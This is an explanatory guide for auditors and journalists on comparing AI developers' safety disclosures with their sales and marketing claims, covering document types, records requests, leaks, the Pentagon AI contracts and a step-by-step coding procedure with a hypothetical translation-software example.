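# Comparing AI Developers' Safety Claims with Their Sales and Marketing Materials

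## What developers say about safety, what they tell customers, and why the two differ

An AI developer tells researchers and regulators about a product's tests, risks and limits, and tells customers what the product can do. A safety claim is a developer's statement about a product's limits, risks, safeguards or forbidden uses. A sales claim is a statement the developer makes to win or keep customers about what the product does, or how well or safely it does it. To compare the two, an auditor or journalist pairs a safety claim with a sales claim about the same property of the same version of the product. This claim pair is a mismatch if readers cannot take both claims at face value.

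Regulators have begun to request safety documents and marketing materials together. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and also covered marketing materials, according to *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (International Business Times, 2026).

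### The safety documents

Most safety claims appear in six kinds of document. Who writes each kind varies by company, and at a small company one person may draft several.

| Document | Contents | Usual authors and readers | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | A model's tests, risks and safeguards | Research, safety and policy staff, for researchers, journalists, regulators and technical buyers | Mainly reputation, plus penalties under newer disclosure laws |
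| Safety framework | Which dangers the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them | Safety and policy staff, for governments, researchers and the public | An accusation of breaking a public promise |
| Usage policy | What customers may not do with the product | Policy and legal staff, for customers | Lost customers if the rules are too strict, scandal if they are too loose |
| Terms of service | The contract, including what the company declines to guarantee | Lawyers, for customers and, in a dispute, a court | Liability that the company meant to avoid |
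| Regulatory submission | Evidence or incident reports that a law requires | Regulatory staff and lawyers, for one agency, often in confidence | Fines, or loss of permission to sell |
| Risk factors in a prospectus | Whatever could hurt the value of the shares | Law firms and company lawyers, for investors | Shareholder lawsuits, or action by the securities regulator |

The system card descends from the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a short document on a model's intended use and test results. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 ran to 124 pages. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compared eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta and found that developers repeatedly condense their internal test results into a scorecard or a statement about a threshold, then rely on their safety frameworks to define what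 the result means. OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk overall because its highest score in any category was medium, for persuasion. Readers have to look up what OpenAI means by "medium" before they can compare the rating with a sales claim. Anthropic describes its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, as a set of safeguards in proportion to the risks it has identified.

Some model cards give outsiders little information to compare with marketing claims. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covered 100 model cards and found technical categories in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, frequently rely on a general warning that the model "may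 generate harmful content", without explaining how they tested it or under what conditions its safety degrades. That warning is true of almost any language model, so it is unlikely to contradict a marketing claim. Precise claims can also be hard to verify. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an outsider can observe whether a model refuses a request, but cannot necessarily confirm a statement about its training or internal components by using it.

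Keeping to a usage policy can cost a developer sales. Anthropic refused to allow every lawful military use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using them (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). By contrast, lawyers write terms of service to protect the company. These terms commonly disclaim any guarantee that the output is accurate, regardless of what sales staff have told the customer.

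Risk factors need the most careful reading, because they are weak evidence that a company expects the harms it lists. Any company that sells shares to the US public must list the things that could hurt investors. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that this list fills 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, against 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Outside law firms work on these sections. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* names Wilson Sonsini for Anthropic's listing, and Cooley and Wachtell for OpenAI's. Lawyers have good reason to include a risk, because shareholders can sue over a danger the company left out but rarely sue over one it described too gloomily. That incentive may be growing. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) reports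 that the enforcement chief of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told Reuters the agency is examining what AI companies disclose to investors.

But a prospectus is also meant to attract investors. Nolan thought Anthropic's contained perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever made by a company going public. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the same filing that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. Nolan was comparing the filing with those of other companies, while Mowshowitz was writing for people who already knew Anthropic's warnings.

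### The sales documents

| Document | Contents | Usual authors and readers | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch post | The announcement of a product, often with test scores and customers' praise | Marketing and research staff, for the press, developers and buyers | A public correction, or a regulator's inquiry |
| Sales deck | Slides for a meeting | Sales staff, for one prospective customer | A lost account or a contract dispute, rarely anything public |
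| Bid response | Written answers to a buyer's requirements | A bid team with engineers and lawyers, for procurement officials | Disqualification, or breach of contract if the buyer writes the answers into it |
| Brochure | A summary of features and benefits | Marketing staff, for buyers comparing suppliers | Complaints about misleading advertising |
| Demonstration | The product at work on chosen examples, live or on video | Sales engineers or marketing staff, for buyers or the public | Embarrassment if it fails live, complaints if a video misleads |
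| Advertisement | A short claim or image | Marketing staff and agencies, for the public | Challenges from competitors, advertising bodies and regulators |

Competitors and regulators can read an advertisement, but usually only the people in the room see a sales deck, so a claim on a slide may go unchallenged for as long as the customer is happy. Demonstrations are also hard to challenge, because much of what they convey is never put into words. In *AI Washing and the Law*, Protzmann, an attorney at the National Advertising Division (a US self-regulatory body), warns that a video can exaggerate a product's abilities without making a false statement. Protzmann's example is Google's promotional material for Gemini, which implied smoother real-time performance than the product may consistently deliver.

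A statement about safety is also a sales claim when a company makes it to win a customer. Ortutay notes that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing how seriously it takes safety. The same sentence can therefore appear in both a safety framework and a sales pitch.

### The two directions of the gap

One way the two differ is that a company promises customers more reliability or safety than its own safety document supports. For example, a hypothetical developer of an assistant for lawyers might report in its system card that 4% of answers in its tests cited a court case that does not exist, while its sales deck promises "citations you can file without checking." A law firm that has seen only the deck could skip a check that the test results show is needed.

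A company may also offer customers a use that its own policy forbids. For example, a hypothetical maker of recruitment software states in its usage policy, "Customers may not reject applicants without review by a person." Its salesperson tells a retailer, "Clear 5,000 applications overnight, with no recruiter involved." The salesperson may be describing the software's performance accurately, but a retailer that uses it this way would break its contract and could lose access to the product. The harm is greater for job applicants and for anyone who believed the policy was a real safeguard.

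Somebody has to measure how often the legal assistant invents cases. A measurement would settle nothing for the recruitment software, but it would help to know whether the company has ever enforced its policy and whether it grants exceptions.

### Innocent causes and commercial ones

Many differences between developers' safety claims and their marketing have mundane explanations. In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) describe companies that must now produce a growing number of AI disclosures for different audiences, on different timelines and in different formats, alongside their investor decks, websites and marketing. All three are partners at Cooley advising companies on how to avoid litigation, so they write from the companies' perspective. They recommend that the compliance, securities and communications teams send every statement about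 AI through one shared review, which suggests that companies don't already do this routinely.

Dates matter more for AI than for most products. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that even an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it, and users change their behaviour. A system card from March and a brochure from September can therefore disagree even if both were accurate when published. Documents published on the same day can also describe different versions of a model. As Samadi notes, OpenAI cautioned in the system card for its model o1 that it had tested a near-final version, and that the final parameters and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything) could change the released product's performance.

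Sales claims can also differ from safety claims because they describe the whole product a customer buys, not just the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) reports that most developers' system cards cover only the model and leave out the access controls, logging and usage limits around it. If a company adds a filter that catches most of the errors listed in the card, its sales staff can truthfully claim more than the card supports. In its report on Muse Spark, Meta judged that the model probably reached a high-risk category in chemistry and biology before safeguards, but that the remaining risk was acceptable once they were in place. Comparing the first judgment with a brochure for the finished product would create a false mismatch.

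The rest of the difference comes from the level of detail. Lawyers draft a disclosure to meet a particular legal requirement, so it covers a specific model and risk, while a chief executive on stage talks about "our AI". Pao and colleagues imagine a company whose transparency report describes incident reporting for one family of models, and whose chief executive then tells investors that the reporting covers every system customers have built on those models. Probably nobody in this example meant to lie, but the investors would still be wrong about what they were buying.

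Commercial pressure is another reason the two differ. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, attributes exaggeration about AI to the customers, investment and reputation it brings, and to the difficulty outsiders have in verifying technical claims. Sales staff whose pay depends on closing deals have little reason to mention a failure rate. The company can also benefit from the contradiction, because the pitch wins the customer and, if things go wrong, the company can point to a warning in a document the customer never opened.

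In practice, it is hard to tell innocent mismatches from commercially motivated ones, because an honest mistake that helps sales tends to survive when nobody inside the company is looking for it, as is usually the case. One rough check is to count how many mismatches flatter the product and how many undersell it. Carelessness alone should produce some of each, so if every mismatch in a batch flatters the product, carelessness is a poor explanation for the batch, even though any single mismatch might be an accident.

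### Broken promises and "AI washing"

A broken safety promise is easy to confuse with a mismatch between a company's documents. Suppose a developer pledges in its safety framework to have outsiders test every model before release, and then releases one without those tests. It has broken its promise, whatever its sales materials claim. Brundage and colleagues call for independent auditors with access to confidential records to check for this, since the alternative is companies "checking their own homework". Comparing public documents will not reveal the broken promise, because a safety framework and a brochure can agree and both be untrue. For the same reason, a sales claim can't be judged by assuming that the same company's safety claim is true.

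The other gap is between an advertisement for AI and a product with no AI in it. This is "AI washing" in the narrow sense, a term modelled on "greenwashing", which means exaggerating a product's environmental benefits. The SEC (2024) used the term this way when it charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, with claiming to use AI in ways they did not. They paid a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings. A more recent case involved "Active Listening", an advertising service that supposedly used AI to target people based on their conversations near smart devices. The FTC said the three firms behind it used no voice data and were reselling email lists at a markup. The FTC (2026) finalized its orders against them in August, for a total of $930,000. According to RBR's *FTC: Cox Media Group Sold Bogus AI Ad Service*, two of the firms had supplied sales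 pitches to the third, Cox Media Group, so the company that makes a claim to customers is not always the one that wrote it.

Many writers use "AI-washing" more broadly. Protzmann applies it to any exaggeration of what a product's AI can do. Elsayed lists six types: claiming AI where there is none, overstating autonomy or accuracy, using vague vocabulary, adding token features, concealing limitations, and publishing ethics pledges with no policy or audit behind them. *AI-washing* (2025) also includes firms that use AI and deny it. In 2026 newspapers began applying the term to employers who blame layoffs on AI, which is a different subject.

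The broad sense groups together problems that a comparison of documents needs to separate. Overstating accuracy or concealing a limitation is a mismatch between documents if the developer has admitted the limit in a safety document, whereas an empty ethics pledge is a broken promise. The narrow sense covers false claims that the comparison will often miss. Delphia made its false claims in its SEC filings, in a press release and on its website, so someone comparing the filings with the website could have found no discrepancy.

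## Getting the documents: web archives, records requests, leaks and sales meetings

Companies publish system cards and launch posts for everyone, so these are easy to find. Customers often rely on bids, slides and contracts, which take longer to get. To collect both, an investigator chooses the product, version and dates to study, lists every audience the company addresses, searches each channel in turn, and saves every copy with its date, URL and source.

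### Deciding what to look for

A product's name is rarely enough to identify the model a customer is using. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI bid to supply an AI assistant for Massachusetts state employees through Carahsoft, which resells software to governments. OpenAI's *AI Assistant & Implementation Partner Response to questions* (2025) lists a "Core" version of ChatGPT at $7 to $13 a seat, depending on the number of seats. More advanced models, such as GPT-5 Pro, use up credits, and employees who run out of credits go back to the Core model. Two employees using "ChatGPT" on the same afternoon could therefore be using different models, and a system card for one may not describe the other. The investigator should write down the model, the type of licence and the period before collecting anything.

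The list of audiences should include those that other firms reach on the developer's behalf. OpenAI's web page for government buyers promotes its models for cybersecurity, logistics and national security operations. Carahsoft's own sales sheet for federal agencies offers a "secure, FedRAMP-authorized AI platform" (FedRAMP is the US government's security approval scheme for cloud services), data storage only in the United States, and training by two consultancies, Slalom and BCG. Each of these firms can describe the product to its clients in its own words, and a search of only OpenAI's website would miss those descriptions.

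### What anyone can look up

| Channel | What it yields | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Web archives, such as the Wayback Machine | Earlier wording of launch posts, policies and product pages, with the date of each capture | No pages behind a login, and gaps on interactive sites. Site owners can ask for removal. One capture may combine text and images from different days |
| Advertising libraries run by Meta, Google and LinkedIn | The exact words and images of an advertisement, and often when and where it ran | Many advertisements disappear after a time, though EU law makes the largest platforms keep them for a year after they last ran. No emails or sales calls |
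| Regulators' databases | What a regulator has cleared a product to do, plus recalls and some incident reports | Only regulated products, and very little marketing |
| Securities filings | Risk factors, revenue, and sometimes major contracts | Private companies file little, and companies can black out parts of a contract |
| Court files | Sworn statements, with internal emails and contracts as exhibits | Judges seal some exhibits, and each side files what helps its case |
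| Trade shows | Flyers, slides and conversation aimed at a single industry | Flyers often have no date, and organizers may admit only people in the trade |
| Resellers' and contractors' websites | Price sheets and presentations that the developer does not publish | The wording may be the reseller's own, and files vanish once somebody notices them |

Court filings should be read with the dispute in mind. Anthropic sued the US government after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk for refusing to drop its restrictions on military use. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*, Anthropic justified those restrictions in its complaint partly by citing "Claude's capacity to make mistakes". An investigator could compare that statement with a sales claim about Claude's reliability, but Anthropic had a reason to stress the model's fallibility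 because it was defending its restrictions in court.

Files on resellers' sites usually have no accompanying explanation, so the investigator has to date them from their contents. Carahsoft's sheet is on its public file server with no publication date, but the offer it describes ran from 14 August 2025 to 30 September 2026. One of its links leads to the downloads folder on somebody's computer, which suggests that nobody checked the file very carefully before posting it. A Microsoft presentation pitching OpenAI's technology to the US military was found on a contractor's website in much the same way.

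Procurement portals, where public bodies post tenders and awards, are useful for dates but for little else. HigherGov's *RFQ 26-04261 for AI Assistant and Implementation Partner* (2025), an entry in a commercial database of government contracts, shows that Massachusetts set a deadline of 17 October for bids. OpenAI's answers are dated 30 October, so they belong to a later round of questions and probably differ from its original bid. The same entry values the contract at $5 million to $15 million, which HigherGov labels an AI estimate. OpenAI had asked for $3.36 million a year for 40,000 seats.

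Federal awards are harder to follow. The Pentagon buys much of its AI through "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the usual federal purchasing rules. Poulson explains in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that USASpending.gov, the government's spending website, does not have to list them. A second federal database listed them publicly, but in February 2026 its main website began redirecting visitors to one that requires an account. In October 2025, US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, awarded OpenAI a $3.5 million agreement. HigherGov lists it as "AI platform training", and Poulson found only one online discussion of it by a person.

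Some entries are false. Poulson reports that a security researcher, Ronald Lovelace, planted two $1 awards to OpenAI in the official databases and told the authorities about the weakness, and that both awards were still there months later. Genuine entries can also mislead. The Pentagon announced OpenAI's "frontier AI" agreement of June 2025 at $200 million, while HigherGov lists its potential value as $1,999,999, because the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million of the total. The entry gives the place of work as Las Vegas but describes the work as mostly in the Washington area. It contains no contract text, so an investigator who wants to know what OpenAI promised has to request the contract.

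### Records requests

A freedom of information request is a legal demand for a public body's records, which can include its contracts with AI companies. US federal agencies normally have 20 working days to respond. Many miss that deadline, and requesters then have to go to court. The law firm Mintz (2025) described a lawsuit accusing several federal agencies, including the housing department and the White House budget office, of failing to answer requests about their use of AI in writing rules. Setty (2026), in *Federal Agencies Hit With FOIA Suit Over Palantir Records*, reported a similar suit by a nonprofit over agencies' dealings with the data company Palantir.

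Requests to state agencies can go just as badly. The Shoestring's *Massachusetts' AI program is more than meets the eye* (2026) describes months of negotiation with the state's technology agency, which had listed 40 uses of AI across state government. The agency released details of nine and withheld everything about the other 31. It also withheld cost and usage reports and the technical logs that could have confirmed its claims about protecting residents' data. The reporter appealed, and the state's supervisor of public records ordered the agency to give her office the withheld records for private review, so that it could decide whether the refusal was lawful. The agency had ten business days to hand them over, and the supervisor had up to 15 more to rule.

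Even the nine entries allowed a check on what the state had said about privacy. It had told The Shoestring that privacy was among the values guiding its purchase of an AI assistant, but in the spreadsheet it released, the agency had left the columns for privacy assessments blank for all nine uses, some of which process Social Security numbers or Medicaid data. Officials may have done assessments without recording them there, but the state did not explain the blanks when asked. The Shoestring also found that a licensing assistant on the state website, which uses only public information, had thorough documentation in a public code repository. The benefits department's tool for summarizing calls, which handles medical and immigration details, was already in use although its data plan was still "to be defined".

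The reporter also read tender documents, which many investigators overlook. A state spokesman had said that employees' chats with the new assistant would not be used to train public AI models, and the state's contract with OpenAI forbids this. The state had also attached a draft contract for a Medicaid programme to a request for information from vendors. That draft contained no such ban and was written on the assumption that vendors would refine their models on the state's data. The two documents may not conflict, but a resident who heard the spokesman might assume that the promise covered every AI system the state uses.

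### The lawsuit over the Pentagon's AI contracts

The most revealing records request so far concerned the US military. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas", meaning AI that carries out tasks with some independence. The office did not specify the tasks in its announcement.

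The Intercept, an investigative news site, sued for the contracts with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. It received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily blacked out, and described them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Besides providing software, all four companies agreed to brief the Pentagon on their models, comment on its AI strategy, take part in simulated crises and forecast the risks of their own future products. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats. An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February 2026, provided for company engineers to work alongside military staff, including in "warfighting support settings".

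Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the papers cast doubt on the companies' announced limits, because Anthropic and OpenAI declared "red lines" on autonomous weapons long after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems". But "autonomous systems" could include an unarmed survey drone or a program that patches computer networks, and the contract language quoted by The Intercept mentions them alongside intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. A company could help with those and still refuse to let its model direct weapons. To show a contradiction, an investigator would need the descriptions of what the companies later agreed to deliver, which the government blacked out, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

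Missing pages can also mislead readers. OpenAI's February amendment has an entirely blacked-out section headed "System Oversight", while the papers released on Google and xAI have no such section. A similar section would most likely be in the other companies' contracts for classified networks, which the government had not yet released, so readers could not tell whether the Pentagon had agreed to some form of oversight with OpenAI alone.

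### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* is about one document in the release, labelled P00003, which was an expanded version of OpenAI's contract. It required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". A model refuses when it declines a request, as the consumer version of ChatGPT did when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize targets for drone strikes.

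Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also have meant a model that no longer refuses harmless questions about explosives or troop movements. The contract did not specify which requests the model should accept.

OpenAI denied agreeing to the clause. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft that the Pentagon had proposed, and that the Pentagon had removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. There were good reasons to doubt this. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon only for final, executed contracts and told it to leave out drafts, and none of the pages it received were marked as drafts. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicated that OpenAI had agreed that day to the contents of P00003.

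The government then changed its account. When The Intercept asked whether the document was the final agreement, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested the document might have been a draft and promised a full explanation, then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer wrote that it "was not the final version of that document" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no firm date. As of early December 2026, there was no public report that it had arrived.

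In their denials, OpenAI said it had "never agreed" to such language, while the Pentagon's spokesman said only that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. If the clause had taken effect on 6 February and the amendment of 27 February had then replaced it, the Pentagon's statement would still be true and OpenAI's would be false. The released papers don't show that this happened. The amendment has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out the text beneath it.

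OpenAI's explanation is plausible, because two parties can exchange several drafts under one contract number, and the signed paper shows only that they agreed to something called P00003. Either party could settle the question by releasing the signed text, but neither has. OpenAI's own account does confirm that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refuses. The Intercept claimed no more than that in its headline, which said the Pentagon "asked" for such a model. The site also disclosed that it has been suing OpenAI since 2024 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT.

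### Proving which version was in force

Neither a contract number nor the wording of a records request establishes which version of a contract an agency has sent. The Intercept's request excluded drafts, but that doesn't prove the Pentagon sent none. To show that a clause was in force, an investigator needs a signature that clearly belongs to those pages, the date the clause took effect, and the next amendment, in case it replaced the clause. It's worth requesting every numbered version with its signature page, and asking the agency to confirm in writing which text the parties signed. Both parties should also see the document before publication. The Intercept's questions brought out the dispute before its article appeared.

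Published summaries of a contract have the same problem. On 2 March 2026, OpenAI announced tighter surveillance terms in an update to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), first published two days earlier. At about the same time, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on new language but had not formally signed it. Reporters could not check the wording because OpenAI had released only snippets of the deal. When The Intercept (2026) asked for specific contract language, a spokeswoman sent links to earlier public statements by Sam Altman, the chief executive.

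The investigator should keep an untouched original of each file and record when and where they found it, who supplied it, and any date, version number or signature it contains. They should also record the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, so they can check later whether anyone has altered the copy. For a web page, a full-page image and a capture in a public archive are better than a link, because the company can change the page at any time.

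It is easy to forget to record where a document came from, and hard to reconstruct this later. The search-engine summary for *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the papers as "leaked", although the government released them in a lawsuit. The difference matters because readers of a leaked document have to ask whether it is genuine, whereas nobody disputes that the Pentagon produced P00003, only whether it was the final text. OpenAI's answers to Massachusetts are each marked as confidential, yet the file is on the server of WBUR, a Boston public radio station, and nothing in it shows how the station got it. An investigator who relies on the file should record that gap and ask the station or the state to confirm that the copy is complete.

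### Leaks and marketing aimed at one audience

Some sales material never reaches an archive or a public agency that has to answer requests. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), which the Associated Press published in September 2025, came from a three-year investigation into US technology sold to Chinese police. The companies said publicly that they were not responsible for how customers used their products. The Associated Press (2025) found marketing material in which some of them pitched their technology directly to Chinese police as a tool for controlling citizens.

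The Associated Press's *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role* explains where its reporters' evidence came from. Yael Grauer, a freelance journalist, had obtained more than 20,000 internal emails from Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company that once resold IBM software. A whistleblower took classified government papers out of China, and an intermediary passed them to the reporters. The magazine ChinaFile supplied more than 4,000 procurement bids. Reporters also gathered hundreds of flyers, pamphlets and presentations, often from the companies themselves, at police trade shows, on company websites and on the Chinese social network WeChat. Many of these were labelled "internal".

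To check the leaked papers, the reporters looked up phone numbers from the emails, compared the contents with public information, and found Chinese corporate records that confirmed Landasoft's role as an IBM reseller. Three outside experts on Chinese surveillance judged the classified documents authentic.

The strongest comparisons used a company's own words. In 2019 Dell and a Chinese surveillance firm promoted a laptop with "all-race recognition" on Dell's official WeChat account, according to the Associated Press. The post was public, so a researcher who read Chinese could find it without a leak. The evidence on IBM is harder to weigh. Leaked emails show that IBM's agents in China sold its i2 analysis software to police in Xinjiang, where the government detained Uyghurs on a mass scale. IBM replied that it had no record of any sale to the region's Public Security Bureau and that it had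 cut ties with Landasoft in 2014. Both accounts could be true if an agent made the sale and IBM never recorded the final customer. IBM's reply is therefore evidence about what the company knew, but it doesn't settle whether the police had the software.

Google and Amazon share Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. In the summer of 2024, a Google spokesperson told *Wired* and *Time* that Israeli ministries using Nimbus agreed to follow Google's terms of service and acceptable use policy. Those terms forbid uses that could cause death or serious harm. But The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes a 63-page contract overview stating that the "Adjusted Terms of Service are the only terms that shall apply". The overview was on the Israeli government's public contracting portal.

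Google replied that nothing had changed. Israel's finance ministry refused to release the adjusted terms because they were confidential, so it is not known how they differ from Google's standard terms. A second contract document barred any restrictions on use, including "permitted use" rules, but it covered an online marketplace for other companies' software. The documents undermine Google's claim that its standard policy governs the contract, but they don't show that Israel used the service for anything the policy forbids.

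The Intercept also published part of an email from a Google lawyer, who warned in December 2020 that the company would have to accept a "non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". The lawyer wrote this before Google won the work, so the email is evidence of what Google expected rather than what it signed.

Internal papers are more useful for showing what a company knew when it made a public statement, which the contract overview on the public portal could not reveal. Google said in May 2021 that it was "delighted" to have won the contract. Four months earlier, its lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants had warned that its services could become linked to human rights violations, according to documents reviewed by The New York Times. The Intercept (2025) obtained a confidential report showing that Google understood before signing that it could not fully monitor or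 prevent harmful uses.

### Asking for a demonstration

Much of what salespeople tell customers is never written down, so investigators can only collect it by attending sales meetings. They can register for a public webinar or request a demonstration, then ask questions that matter for the comparison, such as whether the product can reject a job applicant without human review. Afterward, they can email the salesperson to confirm the answer and get a dated, written statement.

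A salesperson giving a demonstration may improvise, so one person's promise is weak evidence of company policy unless it also appears in the slides or several staff repeat it. The company may ask visitors to sign a confidentiality agreement, which could stop a journalist from publishing anything learned there. Some US states prohibit recording a conversation without everyone's consent. Some material is closed to the general public, such as medical device marketing that visitors can see only after confirming they are doctors.

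Posing as a customer raises an ethical question, and many newsrooms allow it only when the story is important and no other method would work. Investigators who give their real name and employer avoid the problem, but may get a more careful pitch than a buyer would. Past buyers are often better sources. A hospital manager or police procurement officer may still have the slides and can explain which promises influenced the purchase.

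### What a journalist, an auditor and a regulator can each get

Journalists can use every channel described so far and publish what they find, but they cannot force a private company to hand over anything. Records requests cover only a company's dealings with public bodies, so a sales deck shown to a bank or a retailer will stay private unless someone leaks it or it turns up in a court case.

An auditor hired by the company depends on the contract for access, and should settle the terms before starting work. The useful records are the current library of slide decks, past bid responses, recordings of sales calls, the log of who approved each marketing claim, and the internal test results behind those claims. With these, the auditor can see whether the sales team had read the system card before writing the pitch, which outsiders can almost never establish. But the company can narrow the scope,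 hold back a product line or forbid publication, so the auditor's report should list what the auditor asked for and did not receive.

Regulators can use subpoenas or similar demands, such as those the FTC sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, to compel companies to hand over internal emails, drafts, test results and sales material, and often to testify under oath. They can usually send demands to resellers and customers as well, so they can compare the sales deck a company hands over with the one a buyer received.

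An agency can demand only material relevant to the laws it enforces, and a company can challenge the demand in court, which may take months. In the United States, material that the FTC obtains by compulsion is also exempt from freedom of information requests, so journalists usually see it only if the agency sues and files it as an exhibit.

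## Turning documents into claims that can be compared

A system card can run to more than 100 pages and a brochure to two, so comparing them as wholes is not much use. An investigator has to break both into single claims, match the claims that concern the same property, and classify each pair by fixed rules. A second person working from the same files should then reach nearly the same result.

### The procedure

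1. Split each document into single claims, each of which could be true or false on its own. "Fast, private and 97% accurate" contains three.
2. Copy the exact words of each claim. Record the product version, the property (such as accuracy or data storage), the scope, any conditions, the evidence the company cites, the audience and the date.
3. Pair each safety claim with each sales claim about the same property. One claim can belong to several pairs. Keep a list of the claims that have no partner.
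4. Classify each pair by asking the questions in the table below, starting at the top and stopping at the first "yes".
5. Grade each mismatch by the harm it could do to people if a customer relied on the sales claim.

| Type | Question about the pair | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of date | Could a change between the two dates explain the difference? | The company writes in March that it keeps customers' text, and in September that it doesn't |
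| Terminology mismatch | Do the claims use the same term in different senses? | In one claim "anonymous" means without names, and in the other it means impossible to trace |
| Contradiction | Is it impossible for both claims to be true, or for a customer to follow both? | "Check every letter" and "no checking needed" |
| Omission of a known limit | Does the sales claim leave out a failing that the developer has found and that affects the use on offer? | The developer found extra errors in medication instructions, then advertised the product for them without mentioning the errors |
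| Scope mismatch | Does one claim cover more products, uses or conditions than the other? | Tests in three languages and a sales claim about 40 |
| Missing evidence | Does either claim state a measurable fact for which neither document gives evidence? | "Saves nurses time", with no figures in either document |
| Consistent | None of the above | Both documents limit the product to typed text |

Difference of date and missing evidence are provisional labels. The investigator should look for more documents before counting either as a mismatch.

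Broad promises need the most splitting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned eight commitments that AI companies began making in 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. One sentence about managing risk became four questions, one each on trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and children.

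Small words can change what a claim means, so a coder who drops the "may" from a safety claim can create a contradiction that isn't in the documents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored "we may consider" lower than "we will". Pao and colleagues advise companies to search their statements to investors for "all", "every", "enterprisewide", "global" and "fully", because these words can turn a general assurance into something a reader can test. An investigator can search a brochure for the same words.

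When two documents use the same word in different senses, the mismatch is easy to miss. Pao and colleagues note that the AI industry has no standard definitions for many terms in governance and transparency. If a word does have a technical definition, the coder should record it, because a court may measure the company's claim against it. One court did this with the self-driving company Cruise's use of "Level 4".

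### A worked example

Suppose a company called Tarn sells translation software to hospitals. On 3 March it publishes a system card with this passage: "In tests on Spanish, French and Polish letters, version 2.0 preserved the meaning of 97% of sentences. For medication instructions the figure was 89%. Staff should check these before sending them. We keep text for 30 days to investigate misuse."

On 10 September Tarn sends hospitals a brochure: "Version 2.0 preserves the meaning of 97% of sentences in all 40 languages. Send medication instructions straight to patients, with no checking. We never store your text."

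The system card contains four claims and the brochure three. The coder's record for the two claims about the 97% figure would look like this:

| Field | System card | Brochure |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Property | Accuracy | Accuracy |
| Scope | Spanish, French and Polish | All 40 languages |
| Conditions | Tarn's test letters | None |
| Evidence cited | Tarn's own tests | None |
| Audience | Researchers and technical buyers | Hospital managers |
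| Date | 3 March | 10 September |

Both claims are about version 2.0, so the six months between them do not explain the difference. They could both be true if the software does equally well in the other 37 languages, so this is a scope mismatch. The brochure's 97% can also be paired with the card's 89% for medication instructions. This second pair is an omission of a known limit, because Tarn had found that weakness and then promoted the product for medication instructions without mentioning it.

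The two claims about checking contradict each other, because a hospital cannot both check the instructions and send them unchecked. The claims about storage may both have been true when they were made, because Tarn could have stopped keeping text between March and September without releasing a new version of the model. The coder therefore marks that pair as a difference of date and looks for the privacy policy in force in September.

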